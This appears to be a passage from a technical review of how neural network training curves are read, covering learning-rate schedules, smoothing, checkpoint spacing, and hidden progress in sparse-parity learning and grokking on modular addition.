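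Their full formula adds this effect to a power law in effective time. After fitting it to three training schedules, they predicted the loss curves of other schedules for models with 25 to 400 million weights, and explained more than 99.7% of the variation. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar success with a simple bowl-shaped model, for transformers trained on images. Neither the formula nor the bowl-shaped model includes a sudden reorganization of the network. A steep fall just after a rate cut is therefore expected in an ordinary run, and a researcher who suspects reorganization needs a fall that can't be predicted from the schedule.

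Developers often change several things at once, which makes the cause of a sudden drop in loss harder to identify. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a small model for European languages whose loss dropped sharply in the last 10% of training. The paper attributes the drop to a larger share of high-quality text in that stage. But the learning rate was falling to zero at the same time, which would lower the loss by itself, so the loss curve doesn't show how much each change contributed.

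Restarting a run can also change a curve's shape. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a large run in which the developers began the second phase from the saved weights, discarded the optimizer's running statistics and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 just before the restart and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. (The paper's heading for this boundary, "The Phase Transition", refers only to the move from one stage of the run to the next.) The developers also restarted the step counter at one, which affects measures of abruptness. A change between steps 1,000 and 1,500 of a second phase has w = 0.5 by that phase's counter, but if the first phase lasted 100,000 steps, counting from the true start gives w = 0.005.

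### Learning rates that the schedule does not show

A constant learning rate η doesn't guarantee that a model changes at a steady rate. Modern language models rescale their internal signals, so the output depends mostly on the direction of each block of weights and hardly on its length, or *norm*. The same update turns a long block less than a short one, so a block with norm r has an *effective learning rate* of η/r.

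Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, compared two training methods, one that fixes the norm of each block and one that lets it change. With the same learning rates, their loss curves clearly differed. The team then recorded the effective rate, η/r, at every step of one run and imposed the same values on the other, and the curves nearly coincided. In the closest match, the final losses differed by less than 0.0002. The plots also show a difference that the learning rate schedule alone can't explain. During a stretch in which the learning rate was constant, the norms in the second method grew, its effective rate fell, and its loss dropped faster than that of the fixed-norm method.

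The sum of the ordinary learning rates is therefore only a first approximation to effective time. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts Luo and colleagues' formula by summing effective learning rates instead, for one group of weights.

Changing the learning rate can also do more than speed up or slow down training. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) covers 108 grokking runs with learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.01, and tracks a measure of curvature that starts to rise before the network generalizes. If a higher rate only made everything faster, the time between this rise and generalization would always be the same fraction of the wait for generalization. Instead, it was 95% of the wait at the lowest rate and 24% at a rate of 0.003, so rescaling the time axis can't make these runs match. On the same task, a researcher could therefore find long hidden progress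 at a low learning rate and very little at a high one.

A constant change of speed is easier to cancel. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit the same S-shaped curve to training accuracy and held-out accuracy,

accuracy(t) = a × erf(s × (t − t*)) + b

where erf is the error function (a standard S-curve), t* is the midpoint of the jump and s is its sharpness. Doubling the speed of training doubles both values of s, so the ratio between them stays the same. The relative width w has the same advantage, because it divides one number of steps by another. Neither measure survives a learning rate that changes between the two jumps. Miller and colleagues found that the longer generalization lagged behind the fit to the training data, the less sharp it was, both in a simple linear model and in a small network that learned parity.

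### Smoothing

Training loss is noisy because each step uses a different batch of examples, so most published curves are smoothed versions. The usual method is an *exponential moving average*. With a smoothing factor of 0.99, each plotted value s_t combines the previous plotted value with the new measurement x_t:

s_t = 0.99 × s_(t−1) + 0.01 × x_t

Suppose the loss drops over 10 steps and then stays at its new level. After the drop, the smoothed curve closes 1% of the remaining gap at each step, so it takes about 70 steps to get halfway to the new level and about 300 to get 95% of the way. If the drop began at step 1,000, measuring from 10% to 90% of the change gives w = 0.008 for the raw loss and about 0.22 for the smoothed one. Smoothing is applied once per logged value, so if the researchers log the loss only every 10 steps, the same setting spreads the drop over about 3,000 steps.

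The delay can make simultaneous changes appear to happen one after another. In a run as short as Gopalani and Hu's pair-sum experiment, smoothing only the loss would make it lag by about 70 steps, so a measure that changed at the same time could seem to change first and look like hidden progress. Comparing unsmoothed values at the same checkpoints avoids the problem.

Gaussian smoothing and a centred running average use points on both sides of each step, so the smoothed curve starts to change before the event, which may look like an early warning. A running median keeps a lasting drop sharp but can erase a brief one. *K2-Horizon* uses a median over 201 steps, which would remove a spike lasting 100 steps or fewer, although the figure also shows the raw loss in grey.

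The plotting software may choose the amount of smoothing. By default, W&B, a popular service that logs training runs, scales the smoothing with the range of the chart's horizontal axis (*Smooth line plots*, W&B documentation). Zooming in on a jump therefore also changes how much the curve is smoothed. W&B shows the raw values as a faint line unless the user turns them off. Its plain exponential average uses the same formula as TensorBoard, another common plotting tool.

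Pooling checkpoints has a similar effect. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) argues for a phase transition during training, partly because one internal quantity jumps to near zero. A second quantity turns positive without a jump, but the paper estimates it by pooling all the checkpoints in a range of steps, which would blur a jump if there were one. Horizontal bars on the plot show how many steps each estimate covers, and so how wide the blur could be. The plot's step axis is logarithmic, so readers have to convert it back to steps to find how long the first quantity's jump took.

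### Checkpoint spacing

Smoothing makes a jump look wider, and widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look like a single jump. Many studies of training use *Pythia*, a family of open language models whose developers released the weights from 154 training steps: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. A change that starts and finishes between two neighbouring checkpoints appears as one jump, even if it was gradual.

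Such a jump gives only an upper limit on w, which is the gap between the two checkpoints divided by the step of the earlier one. The limit is 0.5 at step 2,000, 0.05 at step 20,000 and 0.01 at step 100,000. Up to step 512, each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the one before, so the limit is 1.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models on small tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, and they estimated the onset time as the midpoint between the two. If the jump comes at step 60,000, w is below 0.02, which is abrupt by most standards however the probability changed between the checkpoints. A jump at step 2,000 could have been quite gradual. In both cases, we can't tell from the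 saved weights whether the probability took five steps to rise or 900.

Wide gaps between checkpoints make early changes the hardest to date. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, Pythia models choose the wrong name (here, John) more often than the right one (Mary), so their accuracy falls below 50% before it recovers. The lowest point is at step 2,000 in the official 160-million-weight model and at step 1,000 in the one-billion-weight model. The larger model's neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so its true low point could be anywhere between them. They also had a separately trained 160-million-weight model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip, and its low point was at step 2,850. The later date may be due to the different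 run rather than the closer spacing, but the official checkpoints are too far apart to locate a low point that precisely.

A conclusion can hold even when measurements are far apart. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) estimates when a network's internal representations collapse into fewer dimensions. It reports that wider spacing between measurements can shift this estimate by a few hundred steps, but that at every spacing tested, the collapse came before the network learned the skill on the hard tasks.

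Training-loss logs can partly make up for widely spaced checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) documents that these logs are public for several Pythia sizes, separately from the weights, so anyone can check whether the loss jumped between checkpoints. The same paper masks the area around step 116,000 in the one-billion-weight model because that checkpoint is defective. In a plot, a defective checkpoint could look like a sudden change. Researchers still need the weights to see what happened inside the network.

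*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a way to recover weights that were not saved during training. The experimenters first trained each small network without saving any weights, recording its loss and accuracy every 100 steps. They then chose the steps they wanted, trained the network again from the same seed, and saved the weights only at those steps. At each one, the software compared the network with the record of the first run and stopped if they differed. Training twice takes little compute for small networks but a lot for a large language model.

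### Replotting a jump against distance travelled

A jump could still come from the optimizer taking longer steps, even when the learning rate schedule is smooth and the checkpoints are close together. Longer steps change the network's weights more at each step, so the network improves faster. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by plotting the same jump against several other horizontal axes.

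In three training runs of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, each with a different random seed, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. During the same steps, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words. The drop has a w of about 0.5. The learning rate warmup had ended at step 10,000, and the rate was falling linearly over a million steps, so it changed by only about 1% during the drop. The schedule is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop.

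Chen and colleagues then replaced the step count with three measures of how far training had moved the weights:

- *weight magnitude*, the distance of the weights from zero
- *distance from initialization*, the straight-line distance from the random starting weights
- *path length*, the total distance travelled, found by adding up the moves between checkpoints

The loss still dropped abruptly on all of these axes, and the grammatical attention pattern and scores on a test of English grammar still rose abruptly. If the weights had simply moved faster for 10,000 steps, plotting against path length would have stretched out that period and smoothed the curve. The result is therefore evidence against the jump being just a burst of longer steps. The team also checked the vertical axis by replacing its accuracy scores with continuous ones, and the jumps remained.

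The control has some weaknesses. The path length is an approximation because the team hadn't saved the weights at every step, and adding up straight lines between checkpoints misses any back-and-forth movement. All of the distances also combine millions of weights, so a large change in a few attention heads would barely affect the total if most of the network drifted as before.

The control also doesn't rule out hidden progress. Distance travelled isn't tied to a particular mechanism, and a measure that is tied to one could have been rising steadily before step 20,000. Checkpoint spacing matters too. Chen and colleagues found that the model improved at using short and long contexts at about the same time, but they warn that the checkpoints were sparser by then, which may be why the changes look simultaneous.

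Their method of locating a jump doesn't establish that one happened either. They define the break as the point where a curve's slope increases most over a chosen interval. Every curve that bends has such a point, even a smooth one, and changing the horizontal axis can move it. Evidence that the change was abrupt has to come from its width.

A change can also be abrupt on every axis in one training setup and absent in another. Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that such transitions may come from poor training settings, and they acknowledge that the one they found might vanish with a different architecture or optimizer. If it did, the jump in their runs would still be real, but researchers could learn less from it about how language models must learn grammar.

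### What a plot has to state

A reader can judge the shape of a training curve only if the plot or its caption gives:

- the scale of the step axis, its first and last step, and any restart of the counter
- the learning rate throughout the run, with the steps at which the developers changed the data or the optimizer, and the norm of the weights if they recorded it
- the smoothing method and its span in steps, with the raw values visible
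- the steps of the saved checkpoints, as separate points
- the steps at which the change was 10% and 90% complete

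## Hidden progress in learning sparse parities

When a network learns a sparse parity, its loss stays flat and then drops along with the error rate, so the readout explanation that worked for multi-digit arithmetic doesn't work here. Barak and colleagues studied what happens inside the network during the plateau, using experiments on small networks and proofs for simplified ones.

### Why a partly right guess earns nothing

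If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the odd-or-even rule makes the label the product of the k *relevant bits*. The n bits are random, with both values equally likely. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits.

Suppose the relevant bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄. Multiplying the guess by the label gives

x₁x₂x₄ × x₁x₂x₃ = x₃x₄

because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. The product x₃x₄ is +1 half the time, so the guess agrees with the label on exactly half of all strings. A guess with no correct bits does just as well. Only the exact set does better, and it is right every time.

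The same is true of any rule that ignores even one relevant bit. Flipping that bit flips the label but leaves the rule's output unchanged, so across all strings the output has zero correlation with the label. Such a rule gets its lowest squared error, 1, by always outputting 0. If the network outputs probabilities, it gets its lowest loss, 0.69, by always predicting 50%. Finding two of the three bits therefore improves a continuous loss no more than it improves accuracy.

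But the output of a network with random starting weights depends at least slightly on every bit. It has a tiny correlation with the right product, and training can build on that.

### Small networks solve the task

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of small network on fresh random strings at every step. These included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with a zigzag or wave-shaped response, and a "PolyNet" that multiplies k weighted sums of the input. They varied n (10, 20 or 30), k (2, 3 or 4), the batch size (1 to 1,024), the type of random starting weights and the loss function, for more than 13,000 combinations in total.

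In every combination, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. That is a lenient threshold, but failures were rare with larger batches. Transformers also learned the task, though less reliably.

The number of steps grows roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the type of network. This is close to a known limit. A learner that relies on noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent in effect does, needs computation that grows at least as fast as a power of n proportional to k. Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method, avoids this limit if every label is correct but fails when some are wrong. The networks still found the relevant bits when the experimenters flipped 49% of the labels, so they were probably not using a version of Gaussian elimination.

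### The case against random search

Barak and colleagues give four observations that count against the idea that the weights wander at random during the plateau until they find the solution by chance. If the weights did this, nothing would improve while the loss is flat, and the jump would be due to luck.

Random search over the weights would take time exponential in n, because the chance that random weights land near a solution shrinks exponentially with n. The observed time instead depended strongly on k, although nothing in the networks' design favoured rules that use few bits.

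Random search would produce some runs that succeed early by luck. If every step had the same chance of success, about 1% of runs would finish within the first 1% of the average time, or about 10,000 runs out of a million. In an experiment with a million trials, none succeeded near the start.

Networks that started from the same weights but trained on different random strings had very similar loss curves. The waiting time did vary greatly when the starting weights changed. If noise in the data were driving a random search, the waiting time should have varied widely even from the same starting weights.

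Finally, the exponent increased for larger n, so the favourable scaling holds only for small tasks, at least with a constant learning rate. The number of steps for random guessing among the possible sets would instead keep growing as n^k. Barak and colleagues suspect that training slows down because the weights drift away from their starting point, where the signal is cleanest.

The width experiments are further evidence. If each neuron searched independently, adding neurons would speed up the search in proportion. But in experiments with up to three million neurons, the waiting time levelled off, although very slow runs became rarer.

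This implies that the weights during the plateau contain information about when the jump will come, but not that the network is getting better. The jump would also be predictable for a learner that tried every set in a fixed order, since its place in the list would show how long it had left. The case for gradual improvement therefore depends on how the network learns.

### The Fourier gap

Consider a single neuron that adds up all n bits, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training to make the output agree with the label changes the weight on bit xᵢ in proportion to the average, over all strings, of

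label × xᵢ × (1 if the sum is positive, 0 if not)

If xᵢ is relevant, the label already contains it, so the two copies cancel and label × xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If xᵢ is irrelevant, label × xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The push on a weight therefore depends on how closely a product of k − 1 or k + 1 bits follows the majority of the string, and products of fewer bits follow it more closely. For k = 2, the product is a single bit when xᵢ is relevant, which counts directly toward the majority, and three bits when xᵢ is irrelevant, which barely reflects the majority.

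For odd n and even k, the push on a relevant weight is exactly (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the push on an irrelevant one. For odd k, both are zero by symmetry unless the neuron has a constant term. With 31 bits, four of them relevant, the ratio is 9, but both pushes are tiny, about 0.0025 and 0.0003. Barak and colleagues call the difference a *Fourier gap*, because a function's correlations with products of bits are its Fourier coefficients.

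The quantity being averaged is −1, 0 or 1 on each example, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging over a batch of 32 reduces this noise to about 0.12, still 50 times the push on a relevant weight. But the push points the same way at every step, while the noise mostly cancels out. After T steps, the push adds up to 0.0025 × T and the noise to about 0.12 × √T. If the average push stayed at its starting value, the two would be equal after about 2,500 steps. The relevant weights therefore follow a random walk with a steady drift, while the irrelevant weights mostly move at random.

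The proof for standard networks covers a narrower case. It applies to two-layer networks whose width grows roughly as 2^k, with starting weights of +1 or −1. The batch has to contain on the order of n^k examples, which is enough for the first gradient to identify the relevant bits. After the first step, only the output layer trains. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that small-batch training gathers this information gradually.

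The evidence for the gradual version is experimental. For 15 bits, the team computed the gaps exactly by checking every possible string, and found that the usual kinds of random starting weights often had gaps about as large as in the proven case. In a single neuron with a wave-shaped activation function, the gap also grew during training, which the theory does not explain.

### Weights that move while the loss is flat

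Barak and colleagues plotted the weights on the relevant bits directly. The gap between these weights and the rest widened throughout the plateau, and the loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones. This measure is tied to the mechanism, as a progress measure should be, because the network needs large relevant weights to give right answers. But computing it requires knowing the relevant bits in advance.

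Another of their measures doesn't require this. It is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

ρ(t) = max over i of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

Unlike the combined distances that Chen and colleagues computed for BERT, ρ depends only on the weight that has moved furthest. It eventually grows in proportion to t if that weight drifts steadily, but roughly as √t if all the weights only move at random. The measured curves clearly differed from those of pure random walks.

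Both kinds of curve rise, so a rising ρ is not evidence of learning. The two are hard to tell apart early in training, before the drift overtakes the noise. Barak and colleagues don't try to explain the exact shape of the curve.

### A proof of steady growth with a plateau

Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network to get an exact result. They divided the n bits into k equal groups, each containing one relevant bit. The network computes a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the k sums. The average push on every irrelevant weight is exactly zero, and the average push on each relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights.

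They then assumed *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training that takes infinitely small steps along the exact average gradient, so there is no sampling noise. If the product of the relevant weights is positive at the start, as it is for half of all random starts, every relevant weight grows in size at every moment.

Yet for k of 3 or more and long inputs, the network's error stays at 49% or higher, close to the 50% of random guessing, for almost all of the time before convergence. The share of that time remaining once the error drops below 49% shrinks at least as fast as (n/k)^(1 − k/2), up to a constant. With four relevant bits, groups that are ten times larger make this bound ten times smaller. Each relevant weight has to outgrow the combined effect of the irrelevant weights in its group, which is about √(n/k). The relevant weights grow at an increasing rate, so the last part of this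 growth happens quickly.

This proves that steady internal growth and a real plateau can occur together. But the theorem is about the error rate, which is a thresholded metric, and it uses a loss with no minimum value, so it doesn't show that a continuous loss with a minimum would also be flat.

### A toy network with three weights

A smaller example can. Suppose the network's output is the product of three weights, and the target is 1. The weights start out equal and stay equal, so all three have the same value, w. (In this section, w is always a weight, and "relative width" is written out.) If training follows the slope of half the squared error, (1 − w³)²/2, each weight changes at the rate

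dw/dt = w² × (1 − w³) ≈ w² while w is small

If w starts at 0.01, the approximate equation has the solution 1/w = 100 − t. The table gives values from the full equation.

| Time t | Weight w | Output w³ | Squared error | 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1.000 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 1.000 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 10 |
| 95 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.984 | 5.0 |
| 98 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
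| 99 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

At t = 90, the squared error has fallen by only 0.2%. It goes from 10% to 90% of its total fall between about t = 97.4 and t = 99.5, a relative width of 0.02. The weight follows the same equation throughout, with no new process starting at t = 97. Its first doubling takes 50 units of time, its second takes 25, and its third takes 12.5.

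The wait gets longer as the network multiplies more weights. If the weights start at 0.01, the wait is about 100 units of time with three weights and about 5,000 with four. With two, the weights grow exponentially and get close to 1 in about 5 units.

### Is an accelerating quantity gradual?

The weight in the toy network accelerates too. It goes from 10% to 90% of its total rise between about t = 91 and t = 99.5, a relative width of about 0.1. This is several times wider than the change in the loss, but most people would still call it abrupt. Only 1/w changes linearly with t, and using 1/w instead of w could just be relabelling the vertical axis.

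One reason to take 1/w seriously is that it comes from the equation for how the weights change, so someone who knows the equation could choose it before seeing the curve. But log w is also a natural choice for a weight that grows by multiplication, and log w accelerates.

A test that doesn't depend on the axis is whether a checkpoint from the plateau saves training time. Training that resumes from the toy network's weights at t = 50 needs 50 more units instead of 100, although the squared error at that point has fallen by less than 0.002%. At t = 90, only 10 remain. In a memoryless random search, a checkpoint from the plateau would be no closer to success than a fresh start. By this test, the network makes steady progress throughout the plateau, even though its performance changes abruptly. (Using 1/w to forecast the jump in a real network is harder, since the equation is usually unknown.)

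The reorganization explanation fits the output, which goes from nearly useless to nearly correct in about 2% of the run. But it requires one mechanism to replace another, and in this example the same three weights account for all the progress.

In his Windows on Theory post, Barak groups the parity result with the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, because in both cases measuring a different quantity gives a more gradual curve. Edit distance can be computed from a model's answers, but in parity learning the answers contain only a trace of the progress, too faint to detect with a practical test set. With 8,192 test strings, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy by about half a percentage point.

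### Results from 2025 and 2026

The toy equation also describes some ordinary networks. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replaced a two-layer network with a few numbers whose product has to match a target, and let them follow gradient flow. The resulting curves roughly matched the losses of real two-layer networks learning simple polynomials of random inputs. For a target such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each z is an input, the equation predicts three plateaus and three drops, and the real losses dropped at roughly the predicted times. There is no rigorous derivation, and Turnbull and colleagues call the match surprising. The predictions get worse for targets that make individual neurons specialize strongly, because the equation treats all neurons alike.

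Theorists have also proved hidden progress outside parity learning. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, studied two-layer networks that learn functions depending on only a few directions of the input. Under certain conditions, the network finds all of those directions while its loss stays close to the starting value, and the loss falls only later. Kumar also proves that freezing the hidden layer at a point during this plateau and fitting the best output layer, within fixed limits on its size, gives a squared error more than 0.399 lower than doing the same at the start of training, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1. The hidden layer therefore contains useful information that the network's own output layer doesn't yet use.

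In one of Kumar's experiments, averaged over 50 starts, the refitted error fell from 0.829 to 0.455 in the first 200 updates, while the loss barely changed. The theorem does not cover the target in that experiment. It also requires exact gradients and extremely small starting weights, and it does not establish how many examples a network would need. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a paper on grokking, lists sparse parities and regression problems of this kind as the settings in which researchers have proved hidden progress.

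Another paper asks when progress on a sparse parity can begin. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, consider learners whose hidden layer stays put when the gradient is too weak to measure. They define the *effective width* R of a network as roughly the number of distinct features its hidden layer provides. If N is the number of fresh examples it averages over, the relevant bits become detectable when

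N × R ≈ n^(k − 1)

up to constants and logarithms. With too few examples or too few distinct features, different parities produce the same reading of zero, and the hidden layer learns nothing about the target. A flat loss can therefore include a stretch with no progress at all. The formula may also help to explain why Barak's widest networks were not proportionally faster, since neurons that compute nearly the same thing add little to R.

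For two-bit parities, the theory now covers training that is closer to normal practice. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses two-layer networks trained on small random batches, without the one-step schedule of the earlier proof. The input includes a misleading feature that correlates strongly with the label. The network learns this shortcut first, and the shortcut then suppresses the growth of the parity features. Gradual progress on a skill can therefore stall if the data contain a feature that is easier to learn.

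When k is very large, training has almost no signal to amplify. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the average size of the gradient is below e^(−k/9) once k passes a threshold that depends on the size of the network. For k = 900, this bound is less than 10⁻⁴³, so rounding errors would be much larger than the signal.

The plateau also depends on how the network is designed and trained. When Barak and colleagues used large batches to train wide two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) changes how training updates the hidden layer. On parities of up to 400 bits, networks trained this way generalized after a few passes through the data, while those trained with ordinary gradient descent first went through a long plateau.

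Kumar, who proved the refitting result, also found plateaus with a different cause. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) studies a version of the optimizer Muon whose steps have a fixed length, however small the gradient is. The weights keep stepping back and forth across a low point of the loss, and the loss can stay flat on average for thousands of steps while the hidden layer keeps improving. In deeper networks, freezing every layer except the first produced such a plateau, and unfreezing those layers made the loss fall again. The effect is sensitive to the optimizer's settings, and adding momentum disrupted it in the deeper networks.

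## Hidden progress in grokking on modular addition

In the parity experiments, researchers could watch the right weights grow because they had chosen the relevant bits themselves, but nobody knows in advance how a network that groks modular addition will solve the task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first worked out how a trained network computes its answers, then traced when that mechanism had formed during training.

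### The task and the network

The network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and has to output the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. Every training step used all the training pairs, so one epoch (a full pass through the training data) was one step. Training ran for 40,000 epochs.

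They also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, regardless of the loss. With their coefficient of 1 and learning rate of 0.001, the decay is 0.1% per step, so a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves in about 700 steps.

With each of five random seeds, the network quickly got every training pair right, but the test loss stayed high. Test accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

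### Adding numbers by rotating

The finished network treats each number as a rotation. At frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation of k × a/113 turns, which the network represents by the sine and cosine of the angle. Adding two numbers then means making one rotation after the other. This needs no separate step for taking the remainder, because 113 corresponds to a whole number of turns.

At frequency 14, for example, 100 becomes 12.389 turns, which leaves 0.389 after dropping the whole turns. The number 50 leaves 0.195. These add up to 0.584 of a turn, which is also the position of 37.

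To combine the angles, the attention heads and neurons compute the products in the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for the sine. The last layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = sum over k of α_k × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where α_k is the strength of frequency k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The main network used five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as that of the right answer, 37. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out.

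### Checking the algorithm by deleting parts of it

Periodic patterns in the weights suggested this algorithm, but stronger evidence comes from *ablations*, which delete or replace part of a network's computation to measure the effect. Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores, about 1.4 million numbers, with the best fit of the formula above. The fit explained 95% of the variation, and the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

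Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the outputs raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. The same pattern held one stage earlier in the network, in the neurons, where ten directions of activity carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

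Deleting the rest improves the loss, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise. Four more networks with different seeds learned the same algorithm, each with its own three or four key frequencies.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then applied two of these deletions to checkpoints from throughout training.

*Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the outputs except the key frequencies and a constant. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern, so their contribution should be spread thinly across all the frequencies, and the deletion removes nearly all of it. Restricted loss can therefore be low only if the rotation mechanism gives the right answers by itself.

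*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. This deletion removes the rotation mechanism but leaves most of the memorized answers intact, so excluded loss can be low only if the network has memorized the training pairs. It is measured on training pairs because memorization doesn't help with any others. A rise in excluded loss is a sign of progress because it means the network has begun to use rotations even for pairs it had already memorized.

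The two measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | falls suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The test loss falls during cleanup, after the rotation mechanism has formed. On pairs outside the training set, the memorizing part of the network adds scores unrelated to the right answer, and the rotation mechanism has to outweigh them.

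In a simplified model, the memorizing part adds random noise to all 113 scores, and the rotation mechanism adds a fixed bonus to the right answer. If the bonus equals one standard deviation of the noise, the right answer gets the highest score only about 8% of the time. At 4.5 standard deviations, it does so about 97% of the time. Accuracy can therefore climb steeply as the bonus grows or the noise shrinks.

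Weight decay explains why the noise shrinks. Nanda and colleagues argue that the rotation mechanism reaches the same training loss with smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay removes the memorizing part once the rotation mechanism works. When they trained without weight decay, the network never grokked and the excluded loss never rose. When they trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalized without delay.

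Barez and colleagues describe further support from a 2023 study by Varma and colleagues, which explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that differ in efficiency. From this explanation, Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects and then observed both. In *ungrokking*, a network that generalizes goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on too little data, and in *semi-grokking*, a network generalizes only partly.

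### Is grokking a sudden shift after all?

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is the gradual strengthening of a mechanism followed by the removal of memorized answers, rather than a sudden shift. Their evidence for the gradual strengthening is strong. The formation phase begins at epoch 1,400 and lasts 8,000 epochs, so its relative width (duration divided by starting epoch) is about 5.7, compared with 0.49 for the cleanup.

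However, the restricted loss curve bends when grokking begins, which may mean that the rotation mechanism itself starts to develop faster at that point. An appendix to the paper suggests a possible reason. Each part of a circuit is useful only if the other parts work, so all of them improve slowly at first and then faster together, as the three multiplied weights did in the toy network for parity. The same appendix describes the switch from memorizing to generalizing as abrupt, which fits poorly with the main conclusion.

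Two other measures in the paper change sharply during cleanup. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and then much faster. The *Gini coefficient* of the weights' frequencies, which is near 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when a few have nearly all the strength, rises slowly before cleanup and then steeply. A researcher who had tracked only the Gini coefficient could have concluded that the network reorganizes abruptly.

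But these measures respond to the removal of memorized answers as well as to the growth of the rotation mechanism. If weight decay removes memorization that is spread over all the frequencies, the Gini coefficient rises even if the key frequencies don't change. The sharp changes in these measures are therefore compatible with a rotation mechanism that grew gradually.

Weight decay alone is enough to explain how quickly the memorizing part disappears during cleanup, though the change looks surprisingly fast on a plot. Over 4,600 epochs, weight decay would shrink a weight to about 1% of its size if the loss didn't maintain it.

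The general mechanism therefore forms gradually. What the network relies on for new pairs changes more quickly, and calling that change sudden is consistent with the data.

### What a good progress measure needs

Nanda and colleagues say a progress measure should change before the jump, be causally linked to it, and vary more smoothly.

A quantity's changing before grokking is weak evidence that it measures progress toward generalization. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 small transformers on multiplication modulo a prime and other algebraic tasks. Of these, 179 grokked, all after memorizing their training data. Any quantity that changes during memorization will therefore change before grokking, whether or not it is related to generalization. An earlier version of the paper presented its own measure as a causal precursor of grokking.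 Sivasankar withdraws that claim, partly because the experiment behind it never manipulated the measured quantity.

Restricted loss does well on the stricter causal requirement, because computing it means intervening on the network's outputs and checking which answers remain correct. The Gini coefficient does worse, because a network can evidently generalize without concentrating its weights on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With half of the neurons switched off at a time, these networks reached more than 99.95% accuracy on new pairs, but the Gini coefficient of their input weights was only 0.20–0.26, compared with 0.55–0.80 for networks trained with weight decay.

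The learning rule also affects how many neurons perform the computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds the same periodic computation in circuits that range from concentrated to almost fully distributed. A measure designed to detect small circuits could therefore miss a large one that computes the same thing.

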